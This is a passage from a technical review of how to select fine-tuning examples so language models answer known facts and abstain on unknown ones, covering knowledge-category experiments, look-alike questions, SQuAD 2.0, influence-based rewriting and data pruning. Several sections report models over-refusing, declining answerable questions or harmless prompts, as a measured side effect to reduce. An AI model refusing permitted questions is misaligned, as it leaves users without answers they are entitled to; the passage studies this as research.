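| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 25.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 41.8 |

Training on MaybeKnown facts instead of HighlyKnown ones raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points. About four-fifths of that gain came from MaybeKnown test questions, which made up a quarter of the test set. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions barely changed. The model seems to have learned to retrieve facts it had recalled only sometimes, including ones outside the training set. The benefit did not extend to training on WeaklyKnown facts, which worked less well than training on HighlyKnown ones.

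With early stopping, the natural mixture, in effect a random sample, did as well as the MaybeKnown set, although only about a quarter of its facts were MaybeKnown. A developer who stops training early may therefore gain nothing from picking out MaybeKnown facts. The MaybeKnown set had a clearer advantage after 50 epochs, when the mixture had fallen 1.7 points and the MaybeKnown set only 0.4.

Long training did the most damage with the Unknown set. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, so the model was now getting many questions wrong that it had reliably answered before. From further runs with different shares of Unknown examples, Gekhman and colleagues estimated

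accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k and u are the Known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. In a set that is half Unknown, learning that half should cost about 4.2 points, which matches the measured fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. Early stopping avoids most of this loss because the model learns Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones.

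### Later replications

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in Meta's open models. They sorted facts into five levels by how often a model completed them correctly, using 21 sentence templates and ten samples per template. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,920 questions from one level at a time.

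LLaMA-3-8B did best after training on facts it had recalled 25% to 50% of the time. Its average accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 53.9% for the best-known facts (recalled over 75% of the time) and 45.5% for facts it never recalled. The three levels ranked in the same order for the 70-billion-parameter version. These averages count all five levels of test question equally, although the test set had four times as many questions from the 0–25% level as from the best-known one. Weighting the 8B model's results by the number of questions lowers the three averages to 44.4%, 38.7% and 31.4% respectively, and widens the 25–50% level's lead over the best-known level from 3.6 to 5.7 points.

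The pattern is weaker in very small training sets. *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with 60 training questions, found that the best recall level was 0–25% for one model and 50–75% for the other three. Training on the best-known facts never came first, but it was only one or two points behind, within the variation between runs.

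Several studies have confirmed that training on Unknown facts does harm. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. The smallest model's accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown ones. Their main experiment left out MaybeKnown facts, so it doesn't test whether training on those has an advantage. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also reports that hallucinations appear as soon as a model starts learning new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the damage grows slowly while unknown facts are a minority of the examples about one type of knowledge, then sharply once they are the majority.

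Yang and colleagues suspected that such training teaches a general habit of making things up, and Gekhman and colleagues favour a similar explanation. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented facts. When the invented names resembled real ones, the model forgot more real facts as the number of new ones grew. When the names were random strings of characters, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A general habit of guessing should have caused similar forgetting in both cases, so interference between similar names looks like the better explanation. Under either explanation, replacing the answer with "I don't know" should help, because it removes both the new fact and the encouragement to guess.

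### Relabelling only the Unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half Known and half Unknown and replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right.

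Out of every 100 questions, the relabelled model therefore gave about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 and 57 for the ordinary model. Relabelling removed about 7 right answers and 35 wrong ones, which is worthwhile at any answer threshold τ above about 0.16. It also prevented most of the damage from long training. After 50 epochs, accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8%, and coverage had fallen only to 55.6%.

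The relabelled model declined 41% of the test questions, although only 33% were Unknown. At least a fifth of its refusals were therefore on questions it had sometimes answered correctly before training. Many of these were probably WeaklyKnown, and declining those loses few correct answers, since even the best training set in the table gave only 14% accuracy on that category.

This test used clear-cut refusal examples, because a question counted as Unknown only if the model got all 170 answers wrong. The answer examples came from all three Known categories. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether MaybeKnown answers would still be the best choice once the model could decline.

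### Controlling how well the model knows a fact

With real facts, a developer can only estimate what the model knows. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, use invented facts to control it. Their method, Prereq-Tune, has three steps:

1. Train a small set of added weights on statements about invented people or things. The number of paraphrases of each statement controls how familiar the fact becomes.
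2. Freeze those weights and train a second set to answer questions about the facts. If a fact had fewer paraphrases than some threshold, the target is "I don't know".
3. Remove the first set, so that the finished model has the answering skill but not the invented facts.

The researchers can train the model on different versions of the first set, each containing different facts. The correct label for a question is then the answer if the model has learned the fact, and "I don't know" if it hasn't. These labels don't contradict each other, because what the model knows has also changed. The model can get both right only by using that knowledge.

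The gains in abstention were small. On Llama-3-8B, correct answers to known questions rose from 53.2% to 54.9% and mistaken refusals fell from 35.5% to 33.6%, compared with a model trained on real questions in the style of R-Tuning. Refusals on unknown questions hardly changed, at 85.6%. The unfamiliar facts in this test had no paraphrases, so the refusal examples were again clear-cut.

Liu and colleagues also tried a middle level of familiarity, with answers that began "I think it might be". The model's use of this phrase on real questions was broadly sensible, judging by page views of the relevant Wikipedia articles. They did not compare answers and refusals as targets at this level, but their method would suit that comparison well because the researcher sets the familiarity instead of estimating it from noisy samples.

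### Weighting examples by knowledge

A developer can also keep every question and vary how much each one counts. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) does this with a knowledge score K, the share of five sampled answers that are correct. Each example's loss is multiplied by

w = (5K + 1)/6

so the weight rises from 1/6 for a fact the model never recalls to 1 for one it always recalls. Every training target includes the reference answer. If K is zero, the target also ends with a marker meaning "I don't know". A question with one correct answer out of five therefore counts as an answer example, but with a weight of only 1/3.

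The paper compares this scheme with equal weights and with a reversed scheme that gives the most weight to the least-known facts. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, the model wrongly flagged 11% of its correct answers with the original scheme, 22% with equal weights and 26% with the reversed scheme. The order was the same on medical and science questions, and in a repeat with a second model.

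The weights also change how much the refusal examples count, so the results don't establish that well-known answers are the best examples. Nearly half of the HaluEval questions had a score of zero. Based on the published score distribution, questions with the "I don't know" marker carried about 19% of the total weight under the original scheme, 48% with equal weights and 65% under the reversed scheme. Less training on the marker could explain why the model used it less. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that fixes the refusals' share of the weight and varies only the weights among the answers.

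The method also misses many errors. On HaluEval it flagged 56% of its wrong answers, while the paper's version of R-Tuning flagged 90% of its wrong answers but also half of its correct ones. If a flag counts as declining, the weighted method has the higher payoff only when τ is below 0.23 on the medical questions, 0.32 on HaluEval and 0.55 on the science questions. The weighted method compares more favourably on the paper's main score, partly because that score subtracts nothing for an unflagged wrong answer.

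### Answers and refusals for the same question

In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes generating factual questions from public documents and sampling four responses to each, with a prompt that permits abstention. The team keeps fully correct answers and abstentions, and discards wrong and partly correct answers. The same question can therefore appear with an answer in one training example and an abstention in another.

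A language model separately reviews each question and replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" if the answer, such as a product's calorie count, depends on a particular source or date. These labels depend on whether the question is well specified, not on the success rate p. The team also generated its supervised fine-tuning data mainly with other developers' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The questions those models abstain on may differ from the ones the trained model should abstain on.

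Mixed targets look contradictory, but a model can learn something useful from them. Suppose a share r of the targets for a group of indistinguishable questions are refusals. If the model declines with probability q, its average loss from that choice is

−r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = r. The model should therefore learn to decline in the same proportion as the examples. In Yang and colleagues' Multisample method, which turns every wrong answer into a refusal, r equals 1 − p, so the probability of declining tells the developer how likely the model is to be wrong.

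The K2 filter loses this information because it discards wrong answers. Consider two cases in which the generating model answers a question correctly 25% of the time. If it answers wrongly the other 75% of the time and never abstains, every kept example trains the model to answer. If it answers wrongly 50% of the time and abstains 25% of the time, half the kept examples train the model to abstain.

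Declining at random also lowers the score away from the boundary. With p = 0.8 and τ = 0.5, a model that declines a fifth of the time scores 0.06 less per question than one that always answers. At p = τ, the two score the same.

The case for mixed targets is stronger if each example includes the model's reasoning. The model may recall the fact in one response and answer, but fail to recall it in another and abstain. The two examples then no longer conflict, because the model can learn to base its decision on what it has recalled. The K2 Team justifies keeping both on these grounds, but its report doesn't compare this data with a set that has only one kind of target per question.

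The largest K2-Horizon model became much better at abstaining. On AA-Omniscience, the factual benchmark from Artificial Analysis, the published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from 49 per 100 questions before supervised fine-tuning to 19 afterwards, while its right answers fell only from 24.5 to 23. The fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens of data on many tasks, so the abstention examples may account for only part of the improvement.

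### Choosing the two kinds of example separately

"Boundary-near or clear-cut" is really two choices, one for answers and one for refusals.

| Experiment or method | Answer examples | Refusal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues, category test | One category at a time | None |
| Gekhman and colleagues, relabelling test | All three Known categories | No correct answers in 170 |
| Liu and colleagues, abstention test | Facts the model has learned | Facts with no paraphrases |
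| *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* | At least one correct answer in five, weighted by score | No correct answers in five, at the lowest weight |
| *K2-Horizon* | Correct responses | Abstentions, sometimes on the same questions |

Almost all the evidence for using examples near the knowledge boundary comes from training models to answer, and training them to decline could plausibly work differently. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, the reference answer is still true, and training on it may help the model recall similar facts. Training the model to decline that question suppresses the correct answers it would have given.

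But training on answers to questions near the knowledge boundary also makes the model more likely to answer, and in the GRAIT test both right and wrong answers increased. This is consistent with the result from Gekhman and colleagues, who counted only right answers. By that measure, the boundary-near examples did better in both experiments. Gekhman and colleagues' model could not decline, so every question it failed to answer correctly was an error.

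In theory, training the model to answer MaybeKnown questions and refuse Unknown ones should work well when τ is low. At τ = 0.9, a question with a success rate of 0.5 shouldn't be used as an example of a question to answer, even if training on it improves recall.

The refusal examples need a separate test. A researcher could keep the answer examples fixed and compare training on refusals for Unknown facts with training on refusals for WeaklyKnown ones. The model sometimes answers a WeaklyKnown question correctly, but its most probable answer is always wrong, so refusal is nearly always the right label at τ = 0.5. Label errors would therefore explain little of any difference between the two sets.

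## Answerable and unanswerable questions that look alike

Two training sets can have the same success rates and still teach a model different things, because the wording of the questions matters too. Suppose every question in the set that the model can answer is about a famous person, and every question it can't answer is about an invented one:

- In which year was Albert Einstein born? (Target: 1879)
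- In which year was Tobias Wrenfield born? (Target: "I don't know")

The developer wants the model to learn "decline if you don't know the answer". But "decline if you don't recognise the name" fits these examples equally well and is probably easier to learn. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a rule that gives the right result on the training data for the wrong reason.

| | The model can answer | The model can't answer |
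|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Einstein's year of birth | Einstein's geography mark in his school-leaving exam |
| Unfamiliar name | The home country of a little-known poet with a Finnish name | Wrenfield's year of birth |

The training set covers only the top left and bottom right cells of this table, where the two rules agree. In the other two cells, a model that had learned the shortcut would invent a mark for Einstein and decline to answer the question about the poet.

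All four questions can be clear-cut, so a developer can include look-alikes that need opposite replies without using any boundary-near examples.

Real trivia questions fall into all four cells, which weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. If 80% of the answerable questions have familiar names and 80% of the unanswerable ones have unfamiliar names, the shortcut still gives the right label 80% of the time.

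### Signals for familiar names

Models seem to have a signal for familiar names even before abstention training. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into directions that often have a recognisable meaning. Some directions were active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it couldn't. By strengthening one kind or the other, the researchers could make the model decline questions about people it knew, or invent facts about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

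Google DeepMind trained these autoencoders on the base model, yet the same directions changed refusals in the chat version. Chat fine-tuning probably connected refusal to a signal already in the base model.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to name a sport for the invented Michael Batkin. But when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

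This is the same kind of error as inventing Einstein's geography mark. Training only on famous and invented people would presumably tie refusal even more closely to how familiar the name is. To correct the error, a developer would need examples that pair familiar names with facts the model doesn't know, though neither study tested this.

### Invented concepts as a substitute for rare ones

The easy contrast could still be useful if models treat rare real names much like invented ones. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. Jung and Gonen made 62,411 concepts by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash", and kept only those with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or happened. Any reply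 that didn't abstain counted as a hallucination.

Eight models also received the same questions about real concepts, both rare ones, which appeared at most 15 times in the collection, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with abstention on rare concepts, but only 0.31 with abstention on common ones. Squaring these correlations shows that abstention on invented concepts accounts for about 60% of the variation in abstention on rare concepts and about 10% of the variation in abstention on common ones.

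This supports using invented names in training, since a model that learns to decline them may well decline rare real ones too. But the evidence is a correlation among existing models, and nobody trained a model on invented concepts to test this. It also doesn't show that models were right to decline rare concepts, because Jung and Gonen measured how often models declined, not whether they could have answered. A model that can't tell a rare concept from an invented one will also decline rare facts that it knows. The models that declined invented concepts most often also tended to decline more questions about common ones.

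On average, six widely used open models hallucinated on 16% of questions about whether an invented concept exists, but on 33% of questions about what it means. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures on invented terms were 6% and 42%. A developer who uses invented names should therefore vary the questions, because a model trained only on questions about whether something exists may not learn to decline questions that assume it does.

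### Look-alike questions in SQuAD 2.0

Researchers in reading comprehension dealt with a similar problem in the 2010s. A model had to find the answer to a question in a given passage. Every question in the first version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, SQuAD 1.1, had an answer in its passage, so a model could do well by picking the phrase that best matched the question.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0. For each paragraph, they paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions that it didn't answer. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. The workers also saw existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style.

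For example, one paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty" on whaling without naming it, and then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name. A model that matches words will find "1937 treaty", and one that looks for the name of a law will find the Bald Eagle Protection Act, but neither approach reveals that the answer is missing.

Rajpurkar and colleagues compared these questions with two kinds that a program can generate. The table shows the best model's F1 score on each. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, and a correct abstention earns full marks.

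| Source of the unanswerable questions | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| A program pairs a question with a different paragraph from the same article | 83.0 |
| A program swaps names and numbers, or replaces words with their opposites | 89.6 |
| People write questions that look answerable (SQuAD 2.0) | 67.6 |

On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, the same model scored 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a system that always abstained. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers that the crowdworkers had noted.

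These results show that look-alike questions were harder, but not that they were better for training. Each model was trained and tested on the same kind of unanswerable question. A fairer test would have trained one model on each kind and tested them all on a fourth kind.

Later models did better than people on SQuAD 2.0, but the skill did not always carry over to other questions. *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021) fine-tuned the 2018 language model BERT on SQuAD 2.0. BERT scored 78 on that dataset's unanswerable questions but only 28 on very simple ones about single sentences, such as "When was the arrest?" after "He was arrested for his crimes". When the sentence contained a time or place that could be mistaken for the answer, it scored 21.

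The low score on the simplest questions is surprising. One possible reason is that SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers always had to make sure a plausible answer was present, so the model had little practice with passages that contained none. A training set made up entirely of hard look-alikes may leave out easy cases that the model also needs to see. (The new questions also differed in style and length, so this isn't the only explanation.)

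Scores improved a great deal when Sulem and colleagues first trained the model to label one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or neither. They rose to 76 on questions without a plausible answer and 46 on questions with one. When the researchers used the same data but asked only whether the sentences contradicted each other, the scores were 47 and 26. Explicit examples of text that doesn't settle a question therefore seem to have helped, even in another format.

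Training on look-alikes also caused over-refusal. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on the two versions of SQuAD. The table shows F1 scores on answerable questions for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The last column shows the scores when the researchers added a misleading sentence to each passage.

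| Training data | Ordinary passages | With a misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 70.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 84.8 | 58.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0, with abstention switched off | 91.4 | 75.1 |

The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 was just as good at finding answers in ordinary passages, and better when there was a distraction. It scored lower because it declined to answer too often. If a system calculates a separate probability that the question has no answer, a developer can correct this fairly easily by raising the probability needed to abstain. A language model that has learned to write "I don't know" has no such setting, so the balance of its training examples matters more.

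### Contrast sets and edited pairs

Look-alike questions are also useful for testing. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that dataset builders make small changes to some of their test examples, usually so that the correct answer changes. An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one of the paper's contrast sets, the original passage describes a man called Tom as an alcoholic, and the question is how often he drinks. "Every other night" is a likely answer for that passage, but not for the edited one, which says that he has very healthy habits.

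Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. They also measured consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. Consistency is a strict measure, since a model that is right 90% of the time would get four unrelated questions all right only 66% of the time.

For abstention, a contrast set could pair a question about Einstein's year of birth with one about his geography mark. A model that relies on how familiar the name is treats both questions the same way, so it gets one right and one wrong. Over many such pairs, it would score 50% on individual questions and zero on consistency. A looser approach matches whole groups of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) combines 1,032 unanswerable questions with 2,337 answerable ones chosen for their similar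 meaning.

It is less clear that edited pairs make good training data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested them on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained RoBERTa on three sets:

- 1,700 original examples
- the same 1,700 plus about 6,600 edited versions with different labels
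- 8,300 ordinary examples.

On sentences from other sources, the model trained on edited examples did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. On a test of misleading negative words, it did worse than both. The edited set contained about 70% as many different two-, three- and four-word phrases as the ordinary set of the same size, because each edit changed little.

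Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why training on such pairs can help less than expected. A model learns to use the features that the editors changed but may fail to learn other useful features that they left alone. The edits can also strengthen misleading patterns already in the data. *PairCFR* (2024) adds a training loss that pushes the model's representations of dissimilar examples apart, with the aim of making training on the pairs more effective.

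The same thing could happen with abstention. If a developer creates every unanswerable question by changing a year, the model may learn to check years and little else. Developers should therefore vary the kind of change from pair to pair, and add the pairs to a varied training set instead of replacing it with them.

In reading comprehension, the passage shows why one question has an answer and its look-alike doesn't. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) relies on this when it trains a model by comparing answering with abstaining at adjacent levels of evidence. Questions that a model has to answer from memory are harder because there is no passage to show the difference. If a model should name the host of the 1956 Winter Olympics but decline to name the host in 1952, the only reason is that it knows the first answer and not the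 second, which the wording of the questions doesn't show.

If the model's activations reflect that difference, the pair can teach the model to use it. Otherwise, the pair is two nearly identical inputs with opposite labels, a combination that Zhu and colleagues blamed for over-refusal when they designed CRaFT. A developer could check this before training by testing whether a probe on the activations can distinguish the two questions.

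### Training on only the unanswerable question

For one kind of unanswerable question, training may not require the answerable half of the pair. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained reasoning models on a single arithmetic problem about the cost of a payphone call. The problem gives the price per minute after the sixteenth minute but leaves out the price before that.

The teacher was a frozen copy of the model. Its prompt included an instruction to answer the question if it was answerable and abstain if it wasn't, but didn't label the problem as unanswerable. The model being trained received only the problem. It generated 32 responses at each of ten training steps, and training moved its probability for each token closer to the teacher's.

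The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science.

| Training data | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| None, but with the teacher's prompt | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Payphone problem with the price missing | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| Payphone problem with the price restored | 90.3% | 45.8% | 0.0% |
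| 672 unanswerable problems | 89.1% | 83.4% | 1.2% |
| 1,120 problems of both kinds | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |

Restoring the missing sentence removed the benefit entirely. We would expect this from the method, because the prompt hardly changes the teacher's response to an answerable question, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn. This result doesn't prove that answerable questions are useless in a larger set, but adding them to the unanswerable ones lowered correct abstention by 6.7 points and prevented only about one unwanted refusal in 340 questions.

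The topic hardly mattered either. Li and Gu trained the model on five short, vague questions with no mathematics, one at a time. On average, it then declined 77% of the unanswerable questions, but also 5% of the answerable ones.

One example was enough because the model could already detect unanswerable questions and only had to learn to abstain when it did. Before training, probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.96. In its written reasoning, the model identified what was missing in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, but it still gave an answer in 43% of those. Training reduced that share to 4.5%.

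The question itself shows that the price is missing, but a model may have no sign that its memory of a fact is wrong. Li and Gu acknowledge that their method may not work in that case. They also found that longer training made models decline more of the hard science questions that did have answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found in AbstentionBench that more accurate models tended to abstain better on underspecified mathematics problems but worse on questions about events after their training data ended.

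### Rewriting the examples that matter most

Developers usually fine-tune models on large mixed datasets, in which some examples affect abstention without being about it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for these examples with influence functions. An influence function estimates how a small increase in the weight of one training example z would change some measure f of the model's behaviour:

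I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Like GRAIT, this score compares two gradients, in this case those of the measure f and the loss on z. It also includes H, which describes how the gradients of the training loss change as the model's weights change. In this study, f was the average log-probability of abstaining replies to 300 unanswerable questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. A positive score means that giving z more weight should make the model abstain more.

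Luo and colleagues ranked the fine-tuning examples for each of four open models and labeled the top 2.5% "helpful" and the bottom 2.5% "harmful". One helpful example pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. In one harmful example, the question is whether two obscure pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the answer is a confident comparison.

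They then changed the selected examples and retrained the models. They either reweighted the examples, by deleting them or counting them twice, or rewrote them, by keeping the question and replacing the reply with an abstention or with a reply that encouraged answering.

Reweighting had small and erratic effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting worked much better. The models abstained more when the rewritten replies abstained and less when they encouraged answering, and both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

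There are two likely reasons. First, an influence score predicts the effect of a tiny change in weight on a model that has finished training, and deleting thousands of examples before training starts is a much larger change. Second, reweighting changes only how strongly an example pushes the model, while rewriting can change the direction of the push. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with abstaining replies, the harmful examples' scores changed sign.

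The results for OLMo2-7B show what this did to abstention. The last column is a rough estimate calculated from the published figures.

| Examples rewritten as abstentions | Unanswerable: declined | Correct decisions overall | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 70.1% | 11% |
| Random | 50.2% | 69.5% | 15% |
| Helpful | 59.7% | 70.2% | 20% |
| Harmful | 63.3% | 70.0% | 24% |

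Luo and colleagues describe the increase in over-refusal as minor, but by this estimate it more than doubled when they rewrote the harmful examples. The share of correct decisions changed by less than 1.5 points in all four models, so the rewriting made models more likely to abstain without making them better at judging when to. Selection by influence was still better than random selection, which increased unwanted refusals by about as much as wanted ones.

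The most influential examples were not the most obviously unanswerable ones. Both groups scored above average along a direction in the model's activations that tracks unanswerability, but neither was at the extreme. Rewriting the replies to the highest-scoring examples as abstentions had little effect, probably because many of those replies already abstained.

A developer could therefore get more from correcting confident replies to doubtful questions than from adding more obvious refusals. But Luo and colleagues chose which replies to rewrite without checking whether the model knew the answers. Where it did, the new replies were wrong labels, which may explain some of the over-refusal. Combining influence scores with success rates would avoid this mislabeling.

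### Borderline prompts in safety training

Safety training has a similar problem with look-alikes. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless programming question, but a model that has learned to refuse anything about killing will decline it. Developers test for this with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, as in the XSTest benchmark. Li and Gu used the same approach to check their abstention training for side effects, and Qwen3-4B still refused none of the harmless prompts.

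Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals are related, though. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. Each set had a question about something the model couldn't know, an answerable version of it, an unsafe request, and a safe version of that request. Probes trained to separate unsafe requests from safe ones also separated unknown questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. In the other direction, accuracy was only 58% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. If training transfers as these probes do, adding borderline safety prompts could change how often a model says "I don't know". A developer who adds them should therefore remeasure over-refusal on factual questions.

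## How data quantity and training order change the answer

The GeoDe results favour clear-cut examples, while Gekhman and colleagues' results favour facts the model recalls only sometimes. Both could hold if clear-cut examples help most when data are scarce or training has just begun, and examples near the knowledge boundary help more later. Research on other kinds of classifier supports this idea, but most of it used labels that are more reliable than abstention labels.

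### Few labels and many labels

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, analyse a learner whose examples fall into an easy region and a hard region, which it learns separately. In their worked example, 80% of the examples are easy, and the hard region takes ten times as many labels to learn. With m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one, the expected error is

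0.8e^(−m₁) + 0.2e^(−0.1m₂)

The units are arbitrary, so one "label" here could stand for a thousand real ones. At the start, a label in the easy region reduces the error 40 times as fast as one in the hard region. If the learner samples at random, the two reduce it equally fast after about 4.7 labels in total. After ten labels, one in the hard region reduces the error about 60 times as fast, because the learner has almost nothing left to learn about the easy region.

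Hacohen and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs whenever the error falls fast enough and the easy region is common enough. In the example, if less than about 9% of the data were easy, the learner should start with the hard region. Abstention data probably contain enough easy questions, since HighlyKnown and Unknown questions together made up 60% of Gekhman and colleagues' set.

TypiClust applies this idea to images. It groups unlabelled images into clusters and picks the most typical image from each, meaning the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained with only ten labelled images (and many unlabelled ones) reached 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 points higher than with ten randomly chosen images. With one to ten labels per class, uncertainty sampling and the other active-learning methods did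 no better than random selection. With many labels, uncertainty sampling overtook TypiClust.

When labels are scarce, uncertain examples seem to be a poor choice in themselves. To test whether uncertainty sampling fails only because a barely trained model can't tell which examples are uncertain, Hacohen and colleagues trained a separate network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its more reliable estimates to choose the images. Picking the least certain images this way did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling.

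A typical example is not necessarily clear-cut, since a trivia question can resemble many others whatever the model's success rate on it. Hacohen and colleagues also don't say how many labels count as "many", which depends on the task. A follow-up, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), proposes a test developers can run to find out whether a particular budget is low or high.

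### Pruning a large dataset

The same reversal appears when a developer is choosing which already labeled examples to discard. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a linear classifier. Each example is a list of N random numbers, and its label depends on which side of a fixed plane it falls on. The closer an example is to the plane, the harder it is. Keeping the easy examples works better when the number of examples is small compared with N, and keeping the hard ones works better when it is large.

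Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples carry coarse information about the boundary and hard examples carry fine information. As a rough illustration, suppose N is 200 and a learner has 20 examples. It estimates the direction perpendicular to the plane by averaging them, after reversing the sign of those with negative labels. If the examples are 2 units from the plane, the estimate is about 58° off, and the learner misclassifies 32% of new examples. If they are 0.1 units from it, the estimate is 88° off and the error is 49%, barely better than guessing. Hard examples differ from one another mostly in ways unrelated to their labels, and 20 are too few for those differences to average out. Once the learner has roughly the right plane, it already classifies the easy examples correctly, so only hard ones can show that the plane is slightly tilted.

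They found the same reversal when they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 from scratch. A vision model pretrained on other images needed much less data. Fine-tuning it on the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 (5,000 images) worked as well as using the full set. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) has since proved that keeping easy examples is optimal when data are scarce, and that a slightly modified method of keeping hard examples is optimal when data are plentiful.

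Keeping only the examples nearest the boundary requires knowing where the boundary is. Sorscher and colleagues calculate that if the plane used to rank the examples is 10° off, pruning a very large dataset to less than 24% of its size brings no further benefit. At 20° off, the limit is 46%. The examples nearest the wrong plane may be far from the right one, while a small tilt rarely moves a distant example to the other side. A developer therefore needs a more accurate probe to find questions near the boundary than to find clear-cut ones.

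Pruning can also upset the balance between classes. Every ranking method that Sorscher and colleagues tried on ImageNet, a large image collection, did this, and accuracy fell until they corrected the imbalance. In abstention training, a similar imbalance could change the share of refusals. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reports that choosing which examples to keep by score generally works badly when the developer keeps 30% or less of the data.

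In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, labels are always correct, even for examples close to the plane. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) considers an imperfect judge that picks examples by both difficulty and correctness. It finds that whether a small selected set beats the full one depends on the quality of the data as well as the quantity.

### Ambiguous examples need some easy ones

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) sorted examples from language tasks by how a model's predictions changed during training. After each epoch, they recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct label. The average of these probabilities is the example's "confidence", and their standard deviation is its "variability". Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those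 with high variability are ambiguous.

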